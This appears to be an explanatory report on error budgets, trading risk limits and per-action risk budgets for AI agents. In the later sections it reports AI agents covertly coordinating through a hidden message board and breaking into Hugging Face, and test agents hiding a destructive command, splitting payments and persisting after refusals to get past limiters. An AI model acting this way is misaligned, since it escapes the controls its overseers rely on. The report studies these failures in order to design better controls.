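Google engineers Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) treat a release freeze as a last resort in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*. They suggest trying other measures first, such as raising the share of developers' time that goes to reliability from 5 to 50 percent. They note that an outage that uses up a whole month's error budget in a day would freeze releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable". The freezes they describe from experience were for Black Friday and New Year, not because a budget had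 run out.

Overrides weaken the limit further. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", which lets product managers release an important feature during a freeze. They want managers to use it rarely and to give something up when they do. They also want each use to count as a failure that needs an investigation. With these restrictions, it resembles the separate, recorded allowance in Mohammadi's budget for agents.

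A team can also change the target. Google recommends loosening it when a service misses it but customers are happy, which may well be right, because the target was probably stricter than anyone needed. But if people who want to release something can reopen the target whenever it blocks them, the budget is more a starting point for negotiation than a limit. Google's procedure allows this, since stakeholders who disagree with a freeze go back to negotiating the policy.

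The budget period also affects how long releases stop. Under Google's first handbook, a freeze ended when the service had earned back some budget or when the month reset. With monthly resets, a team that overspends on the first day waits for weeks, while one that overspends on the 28th may hardly wait at all. A service could also be down for 40 minutes on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next, and still meet a 99.9 percent target for both months. Hilton and colleagues prefer a rolling period, in which each failure stops counting after 30 days. They would resume releases only once about 20 percent of the budget was available again.

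A freeze can cause failures later. If developers keep writing features they can't release, the changes pile up and reach users all at once. Hilton and colleagues expect an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze. Small, frequent releases are easier to check and reverse, so a freeze that turns twenty small releases into one large one increases the action scale it was meant to control. A freeze works better if developers spend the time on repairs.

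### Failures that a budget can't handle

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, small and recoverable. When a web page doesn't load, the user tries again, and the thousandth failure does about as much harm as the first. The team can therefore add failures up, trade them against new features and learn from the total. It can't treat leaks of private messages this way. Falzone and Sloss write that Google's products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, and that the error budget for these losses is zero. With a budget of zero, a team freezes changes only after the first breach, when the messages have already leaked.

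The same delay affects ordinary outages, because a service uses its error budget only when it fails. With a 99.999 percent target, a total outage uses up a 30-day budget in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a measurement, so no alert can protect such a target. Google recommends designing the service so that a total outage is very unlikely, such as by giving each change to only 1 percent of users at first. If the change fails completely for that 1 percent, the budget lasts 43 minutes. The limit on action scale protects the budget because it applies before anyone knows whether the change is bad. Google's handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), devotes a chapter to anticipating incidents instead of only reacting to them.

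Services with little traffic can also exceed their error budgets through bad luck alone. In one of Google's examples, a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9 percent target, so it may fail seven requests in 30 days. A single failure uses 13.9 percent of the budget and immediately calls out an engineer, though it may mean nothing. If the service's true failure rate is 0.08 percent, which is within its target, and failures are independent, it will still exceed its budget in about 22 percent of months. With a million requests a month, it would almost never do so.

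Google suggests sending artificial requests, grouping small services together or lowering the target. Each has a drawback. Successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones, and a group's combined results can hide the complete failure of one service. The shop's refund agent would be even worse off. With 300 refunds a month and a 99.9 percent target, its monthly budget would be 0.3 mistakes. One mistake would exceed that, while a month without mistakes would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent, which is ten times the rate the target allows.

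### When AI agents make the changes

AI makes it harder to stay within an error budget because it speeds up change. A team with a 40-minute budget for four weeks can use an average of two minutes per release if it makes 20 releases, but only 30 seconds if it makes 80. To stay within budget at the faster pace, the team has to make releases less faulty, catch faults faster or expose fewer users to each new version. Exposing fewer users means running a smaller canary release, which takes longer to show whether the version is faulty. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's plans for up to four times as much code and predicts that standard canary releases will become a bottleneck. It proposes automated checks that judge a new version's health at machine speed.

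Google also uses AI agents to repair its services, and the error budget helps determine what an agent may do. A separate control system assesses the risk of each proposed action, taking into account the remaining budget, current incidents, other releases in progress and the time of day. Before an agent diverts traffic away from a group of servers, the system checks that enough capacity remains and enforces a rate limit, the same safeguards that AWS added to its tool in 2017. If the risk appears high, the system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and requires an engineer's approval. An agent might therefore divert traffic by itself on a quiet night but need approval to do so at peak load.

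## What have mandatory limits on automated trading achieved?

A software company chooses its own error budget and can renegotiate it when it gets in the way. Firms that trade by computer have less freedom, because the law in the United States, the European Union and Britain requires them to put limits between their programs and the market. Hard limits of this kind have reduced the size of at least one enormous mistake, but the two failures described here happened at firms the law already covered.

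### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains how SMARS failed on 1 August 2012 in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
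2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August the programme began, and orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders for customers it had already served.

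In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, much like a canary release, but the fault couldn't appear until orders carried the flag.

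Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it was adding that much, on average, in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, and the position had lost the same 7 percent of its value, the loss would have been about $140,000. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

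An hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers began sending staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally read such emails. When the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account mixed shares from several sources. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

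### What the rules require

The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) was already in force. It requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that have the wrong price or size or that look like duplicates. It must keep the financial limits under its exclusive control, so a customer's trading program can't raise its own limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

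The thresholds amount to a risk budget, and the rule requires firms to reject orders that would exceed them, whereas Knight's tools could only report a breach after it happened. Knight's compliance department had nonetheless concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost, so the threat of a fine can't have given Knight much more reason to be cautious.

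The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. Its main limits are:

| Limit | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Order value and volume | Block unusually large orders |
| Price | Block orders outside a set price range |
| Messages | Cap the number of messages that place, change or cancel orders |
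| Repeated executions | Disable the trading system after a set number, until a designated person re-enables it |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Alerts | Warn staff within five seconds of a problem |

The limit on repeated executions works like a token bucket that only a person can refill, so it bounds the damage even if nobody is watching. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds. A kill function would have been less useful, since it cancels pending orders but can't undo completed trades.

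RTS 6 also makes firms count an order against their limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. New trading algorithms must start with limits on how many kinds of security they trade, how many orders they send and how large their positions grow. A firm's market and credit limits must take account of how long it has been trading by algorithm, which writes into law the idea that permission should grow with evidence. A firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only under a temporary exception for one specific trade, which the risk department must verify and a designated person must authorise.

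Neither the US rule nor RTS 6 specifies how large these limits should be. A regulator could hardly pick one number for every firm, since a normal order for a large bank would ruin a small firm. Firms therefore choose their own limits, and they have good reason to set them high enough to rarely interrupt a trader.

Regulators have since clarified the rules and updated some of the text. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives October 2025 as the last update to the chapter containing these limits. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which gives guidance on governance, testing and outsourcing. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance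 isn't binding but treats limits that traders can't override as mandatory and warnings they can dismiss as strongly recommended.

### Citigroup, May 2022

An error at Citigroup shows how much depends on the difference between those two kinds of limit. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), traces what happened to it:

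| | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed through warnings that the trader dismissed | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

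The hard limits blocked any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. They stopped 56 percent of the mistaken order, but the remainder was still almost 3,400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The warnings failed almost completely. The trader saw a single pop-up with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, says that 65 of the messages reported hard blocks. The trader overrode all the others with one click. Missing market data had also caused two checks on the order's total value to fail. One displayed the value as minus 58 million, which looked right to a trader expecting 58 million. The other reported that it couldn't find the total but let the order continue. A limiter should refuse an order when it can't measure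 the quantity it limits. The trader also clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct remaining total of $196 billion.

The algorithm that carried out the sale did much to contain the damage because it split the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This is a common way to get a fair price, and here it was also an accidental rate limit. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute for 14 minutes, until the trader noticed the wrong position in another system and cancelled. Deliberate rate limits also helped, as a cap on the rate of messages triggered most of the suspension alerts, although almost every order had sold some shares by the time the trader cancelled.

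The bank lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. The system had produced 284 alerts about oversized orders in the first six seconds, about as fast as RTS 6 requires. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass them on. The covering team spent part of the time phoning other desks to ask why the market was falling. Another monitoring team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

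A hard limit on the order's total value would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion limit since 2013, but the London desk didn't add the same limit until 11 days after the error. That limit is almost 70 times the intended sale, so a smaller error could still get through, though the bank also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The bank had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the turbulence of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since. If the increase had come with an expiry date, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

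The Prudential Regulation Authority found that people had accidentally weakened other limits at Citigroup. In January 2021, managers asked engineers to switch off some checks that duplicated earlier ones, and a bug also disabled the check for repeated orders. That May, the system sent more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitors didn't notice because the disabled check should have alerted them, and an exchange spotted the problem instead. Traders in another part of the bank changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without approval, not knowing they needed it. Only 31 of those changes raised the limit, but the traders were not supposed to control it.

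### Halting the whole market

Limits on individual firms can't help when many firms sell at once. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires each trading venue to have ways to manage volatility. The United States can halt its entire stock market. It introduced these halts after the crash of October 1987, which portfolio insurance (programs that sold automatically as prices fell) had made worse. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent, unless the fall happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

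A halt interrupts the loop in which falling prices force investors to sell, and gives people time to learn why prices are falling. But it also stops willing buyers, and most single-firm errors move prices too little to trigger one. The 4 percent fall during the Citigroup error, for example, wouldn't have triggered a halt.

Critics worry about a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them and so help trigger the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. In this mathematical model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings while the market is closed, so they sell beforehand, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely.

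In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when prices fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when they fell 7 percent. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities immediately suspended the rule. Both times, prices reached the 7 percent limit within ten minutes of the market reopening. If prices moved at random with a standard deviation of 2 percent an hour, they would fall another 2 percent that quickly only about once in 70 times. The rapid falls were therefore probably not just chance, but frightened investors might have kept selling even without a halt.

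US evidence suggests the opposite. The market hit the 7 percent limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13 percent limit. A working group set up by the exchanges reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading, and it found no significant magnet effect. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell to develop or for anyone to detect it. Limits on individual stocks provide more data. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange rose faster as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

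The magnet effect probably depends on the design of the halt. In China, the first halt was only two percentage points from the one that closed the market for the day, so when trading resumed, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. The first two halts in the US system are six points apart.

### Counting accidents that didn't happen

Regulators investigate failures, so the public record contains far more about limits that failed than about limits that worked. When a limit works, the only trace is usually a cancelled order in a firm's logs. Even a complete count of those orders would be hard to interpret, because one mistake can trigger many of them. Citigroup's hard limits stopped 58 orders and generated 65 messages after one typing error. The blocked orders' $248 billion value is an even worse measure of the harm prevented, because the bank could not have found buyers for that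 many shares in a day.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the rules, because the US rule applied to every broker with market access and left no similar group for comparison. Firms had their own reasons to install limits too, as Citigroup's New York desk shows. Even a decade without a loss as large as Knight's wouldn't prove that the rules worked. If such losses happened at random once every five years on average, there would still be a 14 percent chance of a decade without one.

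Regulators can more easily check whether firms have the limits. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, ESMA's guidance draws on a 2024 review of such limits that followed the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of ten trading firms. Most understood their obligations, but their compliance varied widely. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* lists testing and deployment among the weak points, which were also Knight's weak points in 2012.

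The best evidence that limits work comes from tracing individual mistakes through a firm's systems, as the Citigroup notices do. They show that hard limits stopped orders that a person had approved despite dismissible warnings on the same screen. Firms could learn how often limits stop such orders from their own near misses. In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked firms to use their records of accidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. In January 2022, three months before the $444 billion order, the regulator pointed out that Citigroup's reply hadn't mentioned doing this.

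## How can a total risk budget be divided among an AI agent's actions?

Citigroup's hard limits compared each stock order with a fixed size. An AI agent may need twenty different actions to finish one task, and its operator mostly cares whether the task as a whole ends in an accident. Someone therefore has to turn one limit for the whole task into a rule for each action. Engineers have a good method of doing this for vehicles that follow a planned path, but an AI agent's next action is harder to predict. The most developed proposal for agents therefore deducts an amount from the risk budget for each action and blocks any action that would need more than remains.

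### Adding up small chances

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the operator accepts a 1 percent chance that anything goes wrong. Control engineers call this a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of leaving the operating envelope stay below a stated number. The operator can meet it by holding each step to a 0.05 percent chance of failure, because of a rule called the union bound:

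chance that at least one step fails ≤ sum of the steps' separate chances of failure

Twenty times 0.05 percent is 1 percent. The rule doesn't require the steps to fail independently, whereas the failure chances of a chemical plant's layers of protection can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. The table shows three ways the same 20 steps could fail.

| How the failures are related | Chance that any step fails | Failures in a bad run |
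|---|---|---|
| Never two in one run | 1% | 1 |
| Independent | 0.995% | almost always 1 |
| All steps fail together | 0.05% | 20 |

An AI agent's steps are often closer to the last row, since one misread instruction can spoil a whole run. In that row, the operator is 20 times more cautious than the 1 percent limit requires. But the average number of failures per run is the same in every row, and the union bound doesn't limit how many occur in the same run. A shop that could absorb one wrong refund but not twenty also needs a cap on total refunds.

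### Moving risk to the steps that need it

Dividing a risk budget equally among steps wastes part of it when some steps gain nothing from taking risk. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall during the race. Driving close to the wall saves time only at the corners, so a good driver takes the risk there and keeps well clear on the straights.

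Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, does the same for a planned path:

1. Give every step an equal share of the risk and plan the best path.
2. Find the steps where the path stays further from danger than its share requires, and take back most of the unused risk.
3. Divide the recovered risk among the steps where the path is as close to danger as its share allows.
4. Plan again, and repeat until the path stops improving.

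Suppose that an underwater vehicle maps the seafloor in 20 steps, with a 1 percent limit on the chance of hitting the bottom. Its depth at each step varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 10 metres, following a normal distribution. For 18 steps it passes 43 metres above the bottom, where its chance of a collision is only 0.001 percent per step. In the other two it crosses a ridge, which it should photograph from as close as possible. If each round recovers 70 percent of the unused risk, the shares change like this:

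| | Equal shares | After round 1 | After round 2 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each of the 18 easy steps | 0.05% | 0.016% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Share of each ridge step | 0.05% | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.49% |
| Clearance needed over the ridge | 32.9 m | 26.9 m | 26.1 m | 25.8 m |

The shares add up to 1 percent in every column, so the vehicle gets 7 metres closer to the ridge under the same guarantee.

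Ono and Williams simulated a real underwater vehicle travelling over the measured seafloor of Monterey Bay, with 20 steps and a 5 percent limit on the chance of a collision. An older method, which gave every step the same share of the risk, kept the vehicle 99 metres above the bottom on average. Its chance of a collision was below 0.001 percent, so it left almost the whole budget unused. Iterative risk allocation lowered the average to 55 metres, with a 3.7 percent chance of a collision. A third method, based on random samples, reached 51 metres, but its 8.5 percent chance of a collision exceeded the limit, and it took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of travel.

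The older method also used a cruder bound, so equal shares account for only part of the difference. The comparison in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) changes only how the risk is divided. With a 3 percent limit, equal shares left the true risk far below 3 percent, while iterative allocation brought it very close to the limit. The union bound itself overstates the total risk when failures tend to occur together, and *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) found that the bound can remain very conservative even with optimally chosen shares.

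Unlike the vehicle, an AI agent has neither a list of its steps nor a model that gives each action's chance of failure. It can manage without the list by spending the budget as it goes. Before each action, the limiter estimates the chance of failure given everything that has happened so far. If the estimate exceeds what is left of the 1 percent, the limiter refuses the action. Otherwise, it subtracts the estimate and lets the action proceed. The chance of any failure can't exceed the average number of failures. If the estimates are correct, that number equals the average total subtracted, which is never more than 1 percent. The agent has no similar way to manage without the model, which it needs to make those estimates.

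### Charging each action a price

Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposed a pay-as-you-go scheme in two papers of May 2026. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the mathematics. The companion paper, *Insuring Every Action*, builds the system and tests it. The price of an action is a difference:

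price = risk if the agent acts − risk if the safe default happens instead

The safe default might be to save a draft instead of sending an email, or to make a practice trade instead of a real one. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the company running the agent can't pick whichever default makes an action look low-risk.

Risk here is more than the average loss. Chen mainly uses a measure that gives extra weight to large losses:

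risk = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

A larger γ means more caution. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars, its safe default loses nothing, and γ is 0.005 per dollar. The average loss is 10 dollars, but the action's price is 181 dollars. A guaranteed loss of 10 dollars would have a price of 10 dollars.

An agent with a budget of 500 could take this action twice, leaving 319 and then 138. On the third attempt, the limiter would block the action, carry out the safe default or ask a person. The limiter doesn't restore budget if an action turns out to be harmless. It also doesn't add budget when an action reduces risk, because the smallest possible deduction is zero. In *Conservative Bandits*, by contrast, good results from ordinary actions allowed for later experiments.

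Agents with a common budget share a single record, which the limiter updates before it evaluates the next action. Otherwise, two agents could each read a balance of 400 and use 300. A permit becomes invalid if the relevant data has changed since the limiter calculated how much of the budget the action would use. The program that erased DynamoDB's addresses in 2025 had no such protection and acted on an outdated check.

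### Seven classes of action

To compare very different jobs, Chen sorts actions into seven classes by what each action does according to the tool's specification, not by the tool's name or the agent's description.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | view an order | do it, free of charge |
| Adding | save an internal note | do it, free of charge |
| Small payment | issue a coupon below a set cap | do it, free of charge |
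| Changing | edit an address | show the change without making it |
| Destroying | delete a database table | log the proposal |
| Large payment | issue a refund above the cap | draft it for approval |
| Outside commitment | email a customer | hand it to a person |

An action that both pays money and commits an outside party counts as an outside commitment, because the company can't withdraw the commitment on its own. The cap on small payments doesn't rise with the budget, so a company with a big budget can't relabel its large refunds as small ones.

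Some classes of action use none of the budget, which is a weak point because an agent could add a million junk records without reaching its limit. Reading can expose private data, so Chen counts it against a separate budget, but leaves for later work how much each privacy risk should count.

### What the guarantee covers

Chen proves that, with high probability, the total true risk of an agent's actions stays within its starting budget. Nobody can calculate the true risk of each action quickly enough, so the limiter charges estimates that are meant to err on the high side. It refuses any action that would take the total charged over the starting budget, so if every estimate is at least as high as the true risk, the total true risk can't exceed the budget either.

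The difficulty is making all the estimates high enough at once. The second paper uses alpha-spending: it allows a small probability that any estimate is too low and divides that probability equally among the actions. Chen leaves unequal shares to future work.

The estimates may also become less reliable once the agent responds to them. An agent that looks for actions that use little of its risk budget will tend to find those whose risk the limiter has underestimated. Chen acknowledges that standard ways of calibrating the estimates generally fail when an agent's choices depend on them, and that the proof assumes this problem has been solved.

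Even with perfect prices, the guarantee doesn't imply that total risk is lower than it would be without the scheme. Chen gives three reasons:

- The agent's goal may reward something harmful. If refunds become expensive, an agent rewarded for closing complaints might start closing them unanswered.
- There may be no safer way to do the job, in which case the agent just stops doing it.
- Making each step less risky doesn't always improve the overall range of outcomes, because early choices affect which situations come later.

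Another reason is that the price counts only the extra risk compared with the safe default, so harm from the default itself isn't counted. If an agent drafts an urgent repair and the draft waits all weekend for approval, the outage doesn't use any of the budget. Chen therefore calls the result "a reserve accounting guarantee, not a welfare theorem".

### Splitting one action into many

If small payments don't count against the risk budget, an agent can get around the budget by splitting a large payment into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, a 500-dollar refund counted as 675 against a budget of 500 and was refused. Ten 50-dollar coupons then paid out the same 500 dollars without using any of the budget.

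Chen's remedy is to base charges on the running total instead of on each payment separately. Within one customer's account and one time window, the first 50 dollars add no charge and each further dollar adds 1.5. The first coupon then adds nothing and the other nine add 75 each, for a total of 675 again. In general, if each charge is the increase in some function of the running total, the charges add up to the same amount however the agent divides the payment.

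This alone would still let seven coupons through before the budget of 500 ran short, for a loss of 350 dollars. Chen therefore has the limiter check the whole set against the budget before it releases any coupon. That works only if the limiter can identify the coupons as a set, which is harder when an agent issues them over several days.

The protection also applies only within a single account and time window. An agent that can open a second session, use another company's account or work through another agent may get a fresh allowance. Chen leaves it to whoever writes the contract to join these accounts.

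The limiter can also misclassify disguised actions. In one test, an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database tool. A simple version of the limiter classified it as an ordinary outside commitment, deducted 230 from the risk budget instead of 1,000, and let the deletion through. A stricter version that inspected the hidden command blocked it, but that version covers only the kinds of command in the test.

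### Four test environments

*Insuring Every Action* tests the scheme in four environments. Chen measured how large a budget the limiter needed to let half of the priced actions through. Serious actions counted for more in this measure in every environment except the database.

| Environment | Material | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 published recordings of an agent | 576 |
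| Airline | 30 published recordings of an agent | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 replays of agents' proposals | 6,457 |

The largest budget is 22 times the smallest. (One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but it also reports that 55 percent of actions went through at 8,000, which fits the table's 6,457.) Chen points out that the budgets are ordered by how hard the worst action is to undo. A shop can often correct a refund, an airline needs other parties to cancel a booking, and a deleted table is gone unless there is a backup. The exact ratio matters less than the order because it depends on the losses Chen assigned to each action, but it is still a good reason not to copy a budget from one job to another.

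In the database environment, the budget acted almost like a switch:

| Budget | 5,500 or less | 5,750 | 6,250 | 6,500 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $0 | $153 | $227 | $947 | $948 |
| Runs that carried out the destructive action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 53% |

Without a limiter, the average loss was about 1,075 dollars. Deleting a table cost roughly 6,400 dollars, so it was allowed only if the budget was larger than that. With a budget of 6,500 dollars, the scheme prevented only about an eighth of the loss. When one action can do most of the damage, banning that action protects as well as a total budget and doesn't require calculating a price.

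The refund desk results support pricing more strongly. A simple cap on the size of each action let through 75 percent of the weighted actions, with an average loss of 287 dollars. A budget of 700 let through 77 percent, with an average loss of 147 dollars. The simulation also penalized refusing legitimate customers, so the limiter couldn't score well by blocking everything. Roughly halving the loss for about the same amount of work is a large improvement, but the result comes from five scripted scenarios.

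### A live database with three models

Chen also connected three language models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) to a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. The other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each combination of model, task and limit ran five times, for 150 runs in all.

With a budget of 500, the limiter prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs (1,350 dollars on the first task and 700 on the second). This confirms that the software works, but the result was close to certain in advance because deleting the table counted as about 6,360 against the budget. A limiter that refused every change would also have prevented the whole loss.

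With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the needed table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two because it never proposed the deletion in the other three. Its average loss was 540 dollars, compared with 1,350 for each GPT model. The risk under a given budget can therefore depend on the model, so a company that changes its model should check the budget again.

The models also kept proposing actions after a refusal, averaging 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals that would have counted against the budget. GPT-5.4 mini was the most persistent on the first task and the least persistent on the second, so five runs per task are too few to call any of these models persistent in general.

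### The caps that agents have now

Most caps on AI agents in 2026 cover things that are easy to count, such as tool calls, money spent on the model, running time and the length of the output. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on AI coding agents, recommends caps on tokens and time, and a rule that stops an agent or calls in a person when its repeated attempts make no progress.

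Calling in a person after several refusals also improves safety. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly approves 5 percent of the harmful proposals it sees, independently each time. An agent that submits ten versions of a harmful proposal has a 40 percent chance of getting one through. If the third refusal pauses the agent and calls in a person, the chance falls to 14 percent.

Delegation makes caps harder to apply because an agent can escape a limit by handing its work to another agent. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) requires that an agent called by another agent never have looser limits than its caller. This prevents the escape as long as all the agents also draw on one budget.

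Tripathi and colleagues also point out that an agent can stay within a spending cap and still fail, by spending all its money without producing anything. As costs rise, their system pushes an agent that has saved no work to produce a draft or a partial result. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 percent of policy violations, and agents completed 86.9 percent of their tasks.

### Why a spending cap doesn't cap harm

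A cap on computing cost limits waste and stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. It limits harm only if each unit of computing can do a limited amount of damage. An agent can delete a database table with one short command, and checking carefully first makes an accident less likely but uses more computing.

The runs in Chen's live test used an average of about 2,100 tokens over five or six model calls. Bhati cites a test of long coding tasks in which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, around 13,000 times as many. A token cap high enough for the long coding tasks would therefore also allow thousands of table deletions.

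A cap on tool calls comes closer to limiting harm because it counts actions. But like any count of requests, it counts reading an order the same as deleting a database.

Bhati proposes three separate budgets for coding agents: one for money and computing, one for the risk of failure, and one for human attention. Separating them is sensible because an agent can stay well within one budget while exhausting another. For example, a cheap and harmless agent may still send its reviewers more proposals than they can read. Companies have made much more progress on budgeting money and computing than on budgeting the risk of failure. Bhati reports a survey in which 98 percent of specialists in managing technology costs said they now manage AI spending, up from 31 percent two years earlier.

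### Stopping in 35 seconds

Any cap that allows some harm before it takes effect relies on people or software to notice the harm and stop the agent. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system goes down. The system is one of several protections, which include sandboxes and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

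The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, which may be long after the fault begins. If an agent takes one harmful action per second and the company needs an hour to notice and decide, the agent takes 3,600 harmful actions before the decision and up to 35 more before it stops. Halving the time to a decision would prevent 1,800 of these actions, compared with at most 18 from halving the stopping time.

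OpenAI's experience suggests that detection can take much longer than an hour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if "months" means only two, 35 seconds is less than a hundred-thousandth of that time. OpenAI told Fortune that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and that its expanded monitoring now passes on possible problems automatically.

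A fast stop is still useful when software can detect a problem at once, but it can be too slow by itself. At its usual pace, the cleanup agent in Malhotra's talk would have deleted almost 80 more jobs in the 35 seconds after a decision to stop it.

### Do budgets reduce accidents?

There is very little field evidence on whether budgets make AI agents safer. Chen's results come from simulations, recordings and a test database, and Chen lists a trial on a working commercial platform as future work. Tripathi and colleagues counted policy violations, which are easier to observe than accidents but may not predict them well. Bhati ran no new experiments and presents the three budgets as an idea for others to test.

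The underwater vehicle's budget is based on better evidence, because engineers can measure currents and positions and check a predicted collision rate against thousands of simulated dives. For an AI agent, someone has to estimate the chance that an unfamiliar action will go wrong. If every estimate is ten times too low, a budget meant to allow 1,000 dollars of risk allows 10,000.

A company with many agents could test a budget directly by applying it to a random half of their runs and counting the accidents in each half. If accidents happen in one run in 1,000 and the budget prevents half of them, the company would need about 47,000 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need about ten times as many if accidents happened in one run in 10,000.

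## Can harm be bounded by limiting how far a system departs from a trusted one?

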